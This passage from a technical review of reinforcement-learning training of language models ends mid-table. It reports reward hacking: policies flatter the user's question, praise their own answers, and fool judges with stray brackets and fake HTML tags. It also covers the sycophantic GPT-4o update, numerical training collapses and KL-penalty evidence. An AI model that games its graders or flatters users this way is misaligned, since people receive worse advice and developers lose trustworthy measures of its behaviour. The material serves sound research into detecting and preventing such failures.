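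### Rising reward and falling coding scores at DeepSeek

DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training because of earlier exploits and because retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. It excluded both reward models that score the outcome and *process reward models*, which score the reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* describes a GRPO run that supports caution about process reward models. In that run, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses.

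R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also had to handle open-ended requests that no rule can grade, so DeepSeek-AI trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. The team used its own DeepSeek-V3 model to judge each pair four times in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

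A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows that, despite these precautions, the reward rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell. DeepSeek-AI calls this reward hacking and attributes it to biases in the helpfulness reward model. It responded by limiting training on such preference rewards to the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning.

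The curve is weaker evidence of an exploit than that label suggests. The reward model learned from non-reasoning questions and was supposed to measure helpfulness, which Codeforces does not test. A policy could become more helpful in conversation and worse at programming, because training on one kind of task can reduce skill at another. DeepSeek-AI saw a mild version of this when it rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning in one language. The reward worked as intended and the model kept to one language, but its coding score fell slightly. Examples or human ratings of the high-scoring responses would help distinguish the two explanations, but the supplement includes neither.

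Over the whole last stage, R1 itself improved in coding, with its Codeforces rating rising from 1,746 to 2,029. Its score on the chat benchmark ArenaHard rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. The policy also trained on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards in this stage, so the coding gain doesn't show that the preference rewards were harmless. The ArenaHard gain isn't fully independent evidence of quality either, because DeepSeek-AI had used ArenaHard's prompt format to generate the preferences for its reward model. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, are a better check. R1 tied for first place there a week after its release, in a ranking that adjusts for style.

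For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek-AI used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. It still describes longer training on such tasks as an open challenge.

### Reward spikes in rubric training

Rubrics produced a similar problem at the Chinese company Ant Group. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and used it to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on creative writing, empathy and following instructions. In the early stages, which focused on a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without improving. The researchers report "catastrophic reward spikes" that made further training ineffective. An exploit that has been spreading unnoticed would produce an abrupt rise, but they don't publish the reward curves.

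To find the cause, they examined rollouts with unusually high rewards and sorted them into recurring patterns. They then built a filter for two of these patterns: responses that opened by praising the user's question, as in "This is a great question", and responses that praised themselves, for example as well structured and comprehensive. The Llama policy that deceived Liu and colleagues' gold judge also endorsed its own answer, so self-praise has emerged in at least two separate projects without being deliberately planted.

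The filter is a prompt for a language model, which checks a response in two steps:

1. It isolates the first sentence and decides whether that sentence praises the user's question. A sentence that calls artificial intelligence an interesting field does not count, because it praises the subject and not the question.
2. It scans the whole text for favourable remarks about the response itself, including notes at the end and remarks in bold type.

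A response that shows either pattern gets a reward of zero, however good the rest is. Huang and colleagues applied this rule in all later stages. They report that it reduced the spikes and allowed longer, more productive training.

A zero reward removes the incentive to use the exploit, whereas a small deduction might still leave a net gain in reward. But under an algorithm like GRPO, the zero reward has no effect once every rollout in a group opens with praise, because they all tie at zero. Applying the filter from the start of a stage, before the pattern spreads, avoids this. The praise check covers only the first sentence, so a compliment in the second would pass, and neither check covers exploits that the researchers had not already seen.

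It is hard to judge how much the filter helped because Huang and colleagues don't report how common the two patterns were and don't compare otherwise identical runs with and without the filter. The later stages also used different tasks and rubrics. The finished model scored an average of 5.2 points higher than the original across seven benchmarks, but that is the effect of the whole training process.

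### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The failures described so far were all discovered during development. In April 2025, however, OpenAI publicly released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

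OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so this signal could reward sycophancy. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

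A simple example shows how adding a useful signal can reverse the overall result. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 points more than a flattering one on the primary signal, while the flattering one scores 0.5 points more on user ratings. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.5\,w > 0.2\,(1-w), \qquad \text{that is, when } w > 0.29$$

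Training still favours the frank answer when the user ratings have a weight of 0.25, but it favours the flattering one at 0.35, even though the primary signal still has almost twice their weight. Several small changes in the same direction can together cross such a threshold. That fits OpenAI's early assessment that its changes looked beneficial separately but may have caused the problem in combination. The other changes involved memory of past conversations and fresher data.

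Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and went ahead with the release.

The user trial was a poor check on this reward because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to training. A model that learns to win approval through flattery should do well in both training and the trial. The same weakness appears when a policy's exploit also earns high scores from the gold judge, although here the raters were people.

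OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and to system prompts. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes its statement that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and calls the account relatively thin. OpenAI's fuller account of May 2 added the details about the reward. It also committed the company to testing for sycophancy before releases, treating behavioural problems as grounds to block a launch, and giving more weight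 to expert testers.

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, the reward curves or the results of retraining without the user ratings. It is therefore unclear whether the ratings were the main cause of the problem or only contributed to it, and whether longer training made it worse. The case is still good evidence that a flawed combination of rewards can pass a large developer's checks.

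### Frequency and cause

No one knows how often runs fail in these ways, because developers rarely say how many runs they completed without trouble. OpenAI comes closest to giving a total, having released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and withdrawn one for sycophancy. That count is far too small to estimate a failure rate, and it leaves out any problem that OpenAI caught before release or never noticed.

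Published cases probably also overrepresent dramatic failures, because a policy that answers almost every question with "Thought Process:" is more likely to be noticed and investigated than one that has become slightly more flattering or less accurate. Wang and colleagues say that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total collapse and usually produces a model that looks good under evaluation without doing what its developers want.

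Finding the cause would require repeating a failed run with only the suspected part of the reward changed. That is expensive for a large model, and a developer who needs a working product has good reason to change everything suspicious at once. Of these cases, the "Thought process:" run has the clearest cause, because Zhao and colleagues could give the judge the policy's exact responses and see that it accepted them.

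## Experiments on runs that collapse although the reward is sound

Several groups have repeated failed runs with one suspected part changed, which is practical for small models. They used mathematics problems with answer keys, kept the answer-key reward, and changed the numerical software or the update rule. Many of these runs collapse without the model exploiting the reward. The training reward and accuracy on new problems fall together, often after hundreds of steps of improvement.

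### How two programs disagree about one model

Large runs use one program, the *inference engine*, to generate rollouts quickly and another, the *trainer*, to compute the gradients for updates. Both load the same parameters, but they give the same token different probabilities because computers round after each operation and the two programs do the operations in different orders. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if we add from left to right, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 101 if we add the two small numbers first. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, is slightly coarser than three significant digits.

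*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The inference engine, which always chose its most probable token, wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The trainer gave most of these words similar probabilities to the engine's, but where the engine wrote "that", the trainer gave a probability of 56% to a colon and a line break. In batches from a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was tiny, but the largest was close to 1, which means that one program gave that token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

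The disagreement biases the update in four steps:

1. The inference engine draws tokens using its own probabilities.
2. The trainer recomputes the probabilities of those tokens.
3. GRPO divides the trainer's current probability by the trainer's earlier one. This ratio starts at 1, whatever probability the inference engine used.
4. The optimiser therefore treats the rollouts as if the trainer's version of the policy had written them.

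Suppose the trainer gives two words a probability of 50% each, but the inference engine gives them 60% and 40%. In 100 rollouts, the first word appears about 60 times and has too much influence on the update. Importance sampling, which EleutherAI used to estimate rare exploits, can also correct this by weighting each token by the *mismatch ratio*:

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{inference}}(y_t)}$$

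The weights are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so 60 and 40 appearances both count as 50.

The ratios multiply over a whole response. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the product is 1.1 after 100 tokens, 2.7 after 1,000 and about 3,000 after 8,000. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If they are independent and each log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.01, the log of the product over 8,000 tokens has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{8000}$, or 0.89. The two programs' probabilities for the response then typically differ by a factor of 2.4.

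In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the response length. One factor of length comes from adding the errors at every token. The other arises because the two programs' distributions over the preceding text also differ more as the text grows. The actual error may grow more slowly than this upper limit.

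### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model divides some of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters per token. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding error can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert. *Miles v0.1* (2026) notes that these reversals can happen independently at every layer and for every token.

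Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the raw token scores from the training and inference programs. In a dense model, the differences were small and bounded, as expected from rounding. In an MoE model, most differences were equally small, but their distribution had a heavy tail, which grew heavier when the programs chose different experts at more layers.

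Compressing the model to speed up sampling can make the disagreement much worse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) catalogues failed runs on one or a few processors. When rollouts came from a model with 4-bit weights, the mismatch ratio fell outside 0.8 to 1.2 for 18.6% of tokens, and sampling was about 5% slower. In an MoE model with compressed rollouts, 31% of the router's first choices changed.

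*Routing replay* records the experts that the inference engine used and makes the trainer use the same ones. The reported benefits vary:

- *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it a major improvement that made previously unstable learning rates usable.
- *Relax* (2026) found that it cut the mismatch by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B but left the reward curve unchanged.
- Verma says that it does not fix the instability of MoE models.

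These results can all be right, because replay has no collapse to prevent in a run that was already stable, and it removes only part of the mismatch. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the trainer still computes its own internal states and its own weights for the chosen experts.

### A run without mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact uses the trainer's model code and adds numbers in the same order however many responses are in a batch. The paper compares it with vLLM, a standard inference engine, in otherwise identical runs. The first comparison uses REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping, which could hide the effect of a mismatch.

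With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the accuracy reached 53.4%. Both runs used the same reward function, so an exploit can't explain the difference.

The effect also appeared with GRPO on a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the VeXact run, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and the usual recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped almost to zero around step 1,665. Runs with two other random seeds and with a Llama model followed the same overall pattern.

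During the first decline, the KL divergence between the policies before and after the update stayed almost as low as in the VeXact run. Both sets of probabilities come from the trainer, so this divergence can miss a disagreement between the trainer and the inference engine. The errors in the update were still systematic, and the distortion was larger for tokens with negative advantages.

Putting the inference engine's probability in the denominator of GRPO's ratio did not prevent collapse, and the reward in that run also fell to about 0.4. The ratio then accounts for how the inference engine sampled the tokens, but the gradient is still computed from the trainer's version of the model. In a short test on primary-school arithmetic, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

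### Why the mismatch grows

Rounding errors alone would seem to give a roughly constant mismatch, since the programs synchronise their parameters at every step. Yet it often grows during a run. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, attribute this to a bias in the objective. Let $X_t$ be a token's contribution to the GRPO objective $J$. Since the tokens come from the inference engine, the trainer actually maximises approximately

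$$J' \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{trainer}}\Big[\sum_t \frac{X_t}{k_t}\Big] = J + \sum_t \mathrm{Cov}\Big(X_t, \frac{1}{k_t}\Big)$$

The second step works because $1/k_t$ averages 1 under the trainer's probabilities. The covariance is an unintended extra goal. Within good responses, it gives more weight to tokens that the inference engine assigns a higher probability than the trainer does. Dong and colleagues call pursuing such a goal *objective-level hacking*. It need not raise the proxy reward, so it is not an exploit in the usual sense.

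The formula shows that each update is biased, but it doesn't prove that the bias makes the mismatch grow. Dong and colleagues tested whether it does on Qwen3-30B-A3B, measuring mismatch as the standard deviation of $k_t$ over all tokens in a step. They first varied GRPO's upper clipping limit (0.20, 0.24 and 0.28). Tighter clipping made the mismatch grow faster, although even the tightest setting clipped only about 0.35% of tokens at step 400. Clipping removes only some tokens from the update, so it also changes the tokens' relative weights.

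A second set of experiments gives stronger evidence about the cause. Starting from a method whose mismatch did not grow abnormally, the researchers changed the weight of every token with a probability below 10%:

| Weight on improbable tokens | Growth in mismatch |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | no abnormal growth |
| 1.2, 2 or 3 | abnormal, and faster at higher weights |
| 0 | abnormal |
| Random weights for all tokens, averaging 1 | no abnormal growth |

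The random weights had a standard deviation of 0.2, so noise of that size was harmless while a consistent 20% bias was not.

The growth is much larger in MoE models. The last column below converts the measured mismatch into the typical disagreement over an 8,000-token response, assuming independent errors:

| Model | Mismatch at the start | Mismatch later | Typical disagreement over a response |
|---|---|---|---|
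| Dense, 7 billion parameters | 0.0106 | 0.0108 | a factor of 2.6, unchanged |
| MoE, 30 billion parameters | 0.0142 | 0.0266 | from a factor of 3.6 to 11 |

The two models also had different training problems, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. Returning to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent the collapse in the MoE runs, which suggests the problem begins well before the reward falls.

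### Corrections to the update

*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) multiplies each token's contribution by $\min(k_t, C)$, usually with $C = 2$. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 10% and the inference engine gives it 2%, the exact weight would be 5, but TIS uses 2. The cap leaves some bias but stops a few tokens from dominating the update. *Masked importance sampling* instead discards tokens whose ratio exceeds the cap.

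TIS has worked well in several long runs. Dong and colleagues found that it slowed the growth of the mismatch, although it doesn't change how either program computes probabilities. This supports their claim that a biased objective drives the growth. Zhang and colleagues tried several corrections on Qwen3-4B-Base, whose uncorrected run collapsed around step 300. Only token-level TIS prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it, but the eventual collapse was more complete than with no correction. The VeXact team came closest to their zero-mismatch run by combining TIS with a rule that discards a whole response when its accumulated mismatch is too large.

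*Calibrated importance sampling* (CIS), which Yu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, varies the cap with the trainer's probability $p_t$ for the token:

$$\text{weight} = \min\{k_t,\ 1 + \lambda(1-p_t)\}, \qquad \lambda = 2.3$$

The reason is that the same disagreement changes $k_t$ by different amounts. If the trainer's odds for a token are three times the inference engine's, $k_t$ is 2.8 when $p_t$ is 10% but only 1.2 when it is 90%. TIS truncates the first token and leaves the second alone, although the programs disagree equally about both. CIS caps them at 3.07 and 1.23, so it truncates neither. (In practice, CIS also stops the cap from shrinking to the size of a rounding error.)

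*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO) changes the other ratio, the one between the current policy and the policy that existed when sampling began. It replaces GRPO's separate token ratios with one ratio per response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in an 8,000-token response has a ratio of 2.7 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the mean is only 1.0001. GSPO therefore needs much narrower clipping limits, of about 0.0003 to 0.0004, and Verma reports that keeping GRPO's 0.2 broke training at once. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, GSPO was the method in which the mismatch did not grow abnormally. GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight, but it does not correct the mismatch directly.

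Raising numerical precision is a more direct approach. FP16 uses 16 bits, like BF16, and rounds about eight times more finely, but it covers a smaller range. Other groups had found that FP16 made training more stable, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it, their run still collapsed much as before.

Yu and colleagues compared these methods on three MoE models after training on primary-school arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs:

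| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact importance sampling | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop (discards extreme ratios) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

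CIS scored highest on all three models, but it led the best alternative by less than a point each time. On the first model, its default $\lambda$ also scored best on these benchmarks among the values tested. Other positive values gave 32.5% to 34.1%, slightly below IcePop. The comparison measures accuracy after fairly easy training, so it doesn't show which method would best prevent a late collapse.

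A badly chosen correction can be worse than no correction. Lowering the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 on the first model reduced average accuracy to 8.9%, far below its level before training.

### Numerical error or unstable optimisation

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is a problem of optimisation as well as precision. In their runs, the mismatch and the size of the gradients rose together, and cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch without changing either program. They suspect that large updates move the parameters into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

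A simple approximation shows why smaller updates help. The expected progress from an update is proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noise is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore cuts progress per step to a tenth and damage per step to a hundredth. Even if the run then needs ten times as many steps, the total damage falls to a tenth.

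Keeping the learning rate low throughout would waste time early on, when training is stable. Zhang and colleagues therefore base the timing of the reduction on a warning sign, a surge in average response length from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They multiply the step at which the surge occurs by about 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its original value.

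| Model | Length surge | Interval between halvings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 125 steps | stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 204 steps | stable, slightly better accuracy |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 250 steps | collapse, but later |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 160 steps | best accuracy |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 204 steps | lower accuracy on AIME 2024 |

The schedule also stabilised the FP16 run and the run with masked importance sampling. Cutting the training set to a quarter of its size did not make the collapse happen earlier, so the number of passes through the data is a poor basis for deciding when to reduce the learning rate. However, the factor of 1.8 comes from only two models in one family and may not apply to others.

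The two explanations are compatible. VeXact prevented a collapse by removing the mismatch, and Zhang and colleagues prevented one by making the updates smaller. Either fix would work if a collapse requires both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it. The failure of FP16 doesn't refute the numerical explanation, because FP16 reduces the mismatch without removing it. The ZAYA1 report adds that small mismatches tend to cause slow learning or a plateau, not an immediate collapse, when the rest of the training recipe is stable.

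Adding Dong and colleagues' biased token weights to a VeXact run would help show whether the growing mismatch is the sole cause of the damage. If performance still fell, the mismatch would be partly a symptom of bad updates.

### Loss of entropy and tied groups

Some collapses have little to do with mismatch. A policy's entropy normally declines as it learns which responses work. *Long-MDR* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out long searches, distinguishes this from *premature entropy collapse*, in which entropy drops sharply while the reward is still well below what the policy could reach. The agent keeps producing long searches, but they all follow nearly the same strategy. To fix this, the researchers return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus.

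Verma describes a typical case in which entropy fell from about 0.4 to below 0.05 between steps 20 and 50, and the responses in a group became identical. Verma blames GRPO's symmetric clipping. With a limit of 0.2, training has no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one batch, but it can raise another from 90% to nearly 100%. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase further. The same change slowed the growth of the mismatch in Dong and colleagues' runs. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists model architecture and training dynamics as other proposed causes, and adds its own explanation, based on variance that accumulates over a long run.

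Low entropy can stop learning by making all the rewards in a group equal. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ rollouts, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of their rewards as

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}$$

At a success rate of $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group tie is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With 16 rollouts, this chance is 0.003% at a success rate of 50%, 19% at 90% and 85% at 99%. When nearly every group ties, almost no reward signal reaches the update, which is called *advantage collapse*.

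Advantage collapse is harmless if the policy has solved every problem. But it can also occur at a respectable average reward of 0.6, if the policy always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The policy can then learn nothing more from these problems. *SFT Overtraining* adds that the optimiser's leftover momentum and weight decay can erode the policy's abilities further. The usual remedies are to replace tied groups with new ones, sample more rollouts per problem, or remove problems that are too easy or too hard. Ties can't explain the collapses that Zhang and colleagues studied, because their software already discarded tied groups.

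### Starting checkpoints and response length

*Ring-lite* (2025), from Ant Group's Ling Team, links collapse to how a model was trained before reinforcement learning. The team first trained its models to imitate long worked solutions, then used GRPO with rewards from answer keys and code tests. The more passes a model had made through the worked solutions, the lower its entropy was and the sooner its reward collapsed. This held for both an MoE and a dense model. More imitation also changes a model in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that low entropy caused the collapse.

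The most stable starting point did not give the best final model. For the dense model, average scores on four benchmarks after reinforcement learning were:

| Passes through the worked solutions | Final score | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 54.3 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 51.0 | 0.1 |

The team recommends starting from a checkpoint with an entropy between 0.3 and 0.5.

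They also found that large swings in response length came with spikes in the gradient, followed by collapse. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a 500-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 5,000-token response. The total number of tokens also varies from step to step. The team's algorithm, C3PO, instead selects responses until they total about 410,000 tokens and weights every token equally. Response length, gradients and reward were all steadier with C3PO than with GRPO. But longer responses also increase the harm from mismatch, and the comparison did not separate that effect from the effect of uneven weighting.

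### Telling the failures apart

The most useful check is to compare the training reward with a separate measure of quality. The two diverge when the model exploits the reward, as in the "Thought Process:" run, and usually fall together in a numerical breakdown. A joint fall does not prove a numerical breakdown, because Lee and colleagues' length terms also lowered both.

Recording each token's probability from both programs reveals a mismatch directly. Lowering the learning rate is a poor diagnostic test because it would also slow an exploit. Repeating the run with a zero-mismatch engine is a better test because any flaw in the reward would remain exploitable.

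Fixed alarm thresholds don't transfer well between runs. Verma suggests starting with a KL limit of about 0.5, far below Lambert's 10, and says most failures show up on other charts 30 to 100 steps before they affect the reward. The patterns below are tendencies, and one failure can lead to another.

| Signal | Exploited reward | Training-inference mismatch | Entropy collapse | Advantage collapse |
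|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | rises or stays high | falls, often after long improvement | stalls early or falls | flat, at any level |
| Held-out score | stalls or falls | falls with the reward | stalls or falls | flat, may later fall |
| KL divergence | often rises | may stay flat at first | may spike | changes little |
| Entropy | may fall | often abnormal | falls towards zero | often low |
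| Response length | may grow or shrink | may surge beforehand | no fixed pattern | no fixed pattern |
| Gradient norm | may look normal | grows or spikes, sometimes late | shrinks if groups tie | falls sharply |
| Mismatch | no typical change | grows | no typical change | no typical change |

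## Evidence on KL penalties and other limits on policy change

The KL penalty is the standard way to stop a policy from exploiting its reward, because it keeps the policy near the kind of text that its grader scores most reliably. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the penalty prevents over-optimisation or only delays it.

The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence, and in the "Thought Process:" run it was too low to prevent the exploit. Raising it can also block useful changes, because an improvement that is as rare as an exploit and earns the same reward incurs the same penalty.

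### Estimating and placing the penalty

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training software estimates the KL divergence from the tokens in the rollouts. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators, K1 and K3. Some software uses a third, K2. If $u_t$ is the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the current policy's, then

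$$K1 = -\log u_t, \qquad K2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u_t)^2, \qquad K3 = u_t - 1 - \log u_t$$

Suppose the policy gives two tokens 50% each, and the reference gives them 25% and 75%. The true KL divergence is 0.144 nats. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, which averages 0.144. K3 is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second, which gives the same average with much less scatter. K2 averages 0.161, which is slightly too high.

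The software can apply the estimate in two places:

- **In the reward.** It subtracts $\beta$ times the estimate from the reward and treats the estimate as a fixed number. The InstructGPT team did this, and *SeRL* (2025) lists RLOO and Reinforce++ as algorithms that do it with K1.
- **In the loss.** It differentiates the estimate along with the rest of the objective. GRPO does this with K3.

An estimator of the KL divergence can be correct on average but still have the wrong average gradient. When the K1 estimator is used in the loss, its gradient is that of $\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities always sum to 1, so the term adds noise without restraining the policy.

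The table applies Shah and colleagues' gradient formulas to a policy that chooses between two tokens. Each number is the penalty's pull on a token's log-odds, with positive values directed back towards the reference. The last column gives their training results.

| Estimator and place | Token the policy has adopted (reference 0.1%, policy 50%) | Token the policy has dropped (reference 50%, policy 1%) | Training runs |
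|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward (correct gradient) | 1.73 | 0.05 | stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in reward | 1.23 | −0.44 | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss | 0.50 | 0.49 | stable |

Including K3 in the reward further lowers the probability of a token whose probability has already fallen. When the policy samples that token, $u_t$ is 50 and K3 is about 45, so the software subtracts a large penalty from the reward. This feedback could explain the collapses, which Shah and colleagues attribute more generally to bias and variance.

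K3 in the loss has a weakness that matters more here because many GRPO runs use it. On average, it follows the per-token gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, which mainly penalises losing old behaviours. Its pull against the adopted token is less than a third of the correct strength and can never exceed 1, however rare the token was originally. Exploits are usually newly adopted behaviours, so GRPO's usual penalty is weak against the changes a developer most needs it to limit.

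Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with correct answers as the reward. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on university science questions with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss (both relative to the lower score). Llama gained more in mathematics (16%) than in science (4%). Verma recommends putting the penalty in the reward and cites large gains outside the training domain, but the Llama results show that those gains can be small. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes keeping the penalty in the loss, but with K3's value and K2's gradient, which is correct when the current policy generated the rollouts. Correct gradients make the penalty work as its formula specifies, but none of these tests used a judge that the policy could exploit.

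Developers must also choose between a fixed and an adaptive KL weight $\beta$. With a fixed $\beta$, the final KL divergence depends on the reward and is hard to predict. An adaptive scheme sets a target divergence, raises $\beta$ when the policy exceeds it, and lowers $\beta$ otherwise. This lets the developer control the divergence, but they still have to know how large a divergence is acceptable.

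### Tests in which the penalty did not stop the damage

Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. They applied the penalty in the reward, so the bias of the K3 estimator when used in the loss can't explain their results. At every weight, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger weight made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much like stopping the run early. At a given divergence, penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty from all their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on change from one recent policy to the next seemed to cause less over-optimisation than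 an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a language-model judge. They trained the Llama policy against their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, using KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar exploitation at every weight. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so even at a weight of 0.1, the penalty for a KL divergence of 10 nats is only about one standard deviation of reward. A much larger weight might have kept the policy from changing as much, but it would also have limited learning.

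In *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), accuracy fell while the measured divergence was still tiny. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, with a KL weight of 0.02. The reward depended on how many citations, legal jargon terms and words the answer contained, not on whether it was right.

| Step (of 476) | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
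|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The 17-point fall is from 42 correct answers to 28 in a single run, which is only about two standard errors. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $D$ nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 6 percentage points for 0.00725. A 17-point fall is therefore too large unless much of it is chance or the KL figure is an average per token. Sahoo and Shenk don't specify whether their figure is per token or for the whole response. If it is per token, a 150-token response has a divergence of about 1.1 nats, and 0.007 is not comparable with the whole-response figures that Gao and colleagues use.

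The later damage is clear on a larger set of 320 questions, where accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% by the end. The reward for length had made responses fill the 256-token limit, and only 10.9% still included an answer in the required form. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length, which would remove the incentive directly.

### Learned graders and answer keys

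In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a case where the penalty helped a great deal. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on primary-school arithmetic, using either an answer key or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to score correctness. The judge was given the correct answer, but policies still learned to mislead it with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The table shows true accuracy after training.

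| Limit on training | Answer key, 0.5B policy | Answer key, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
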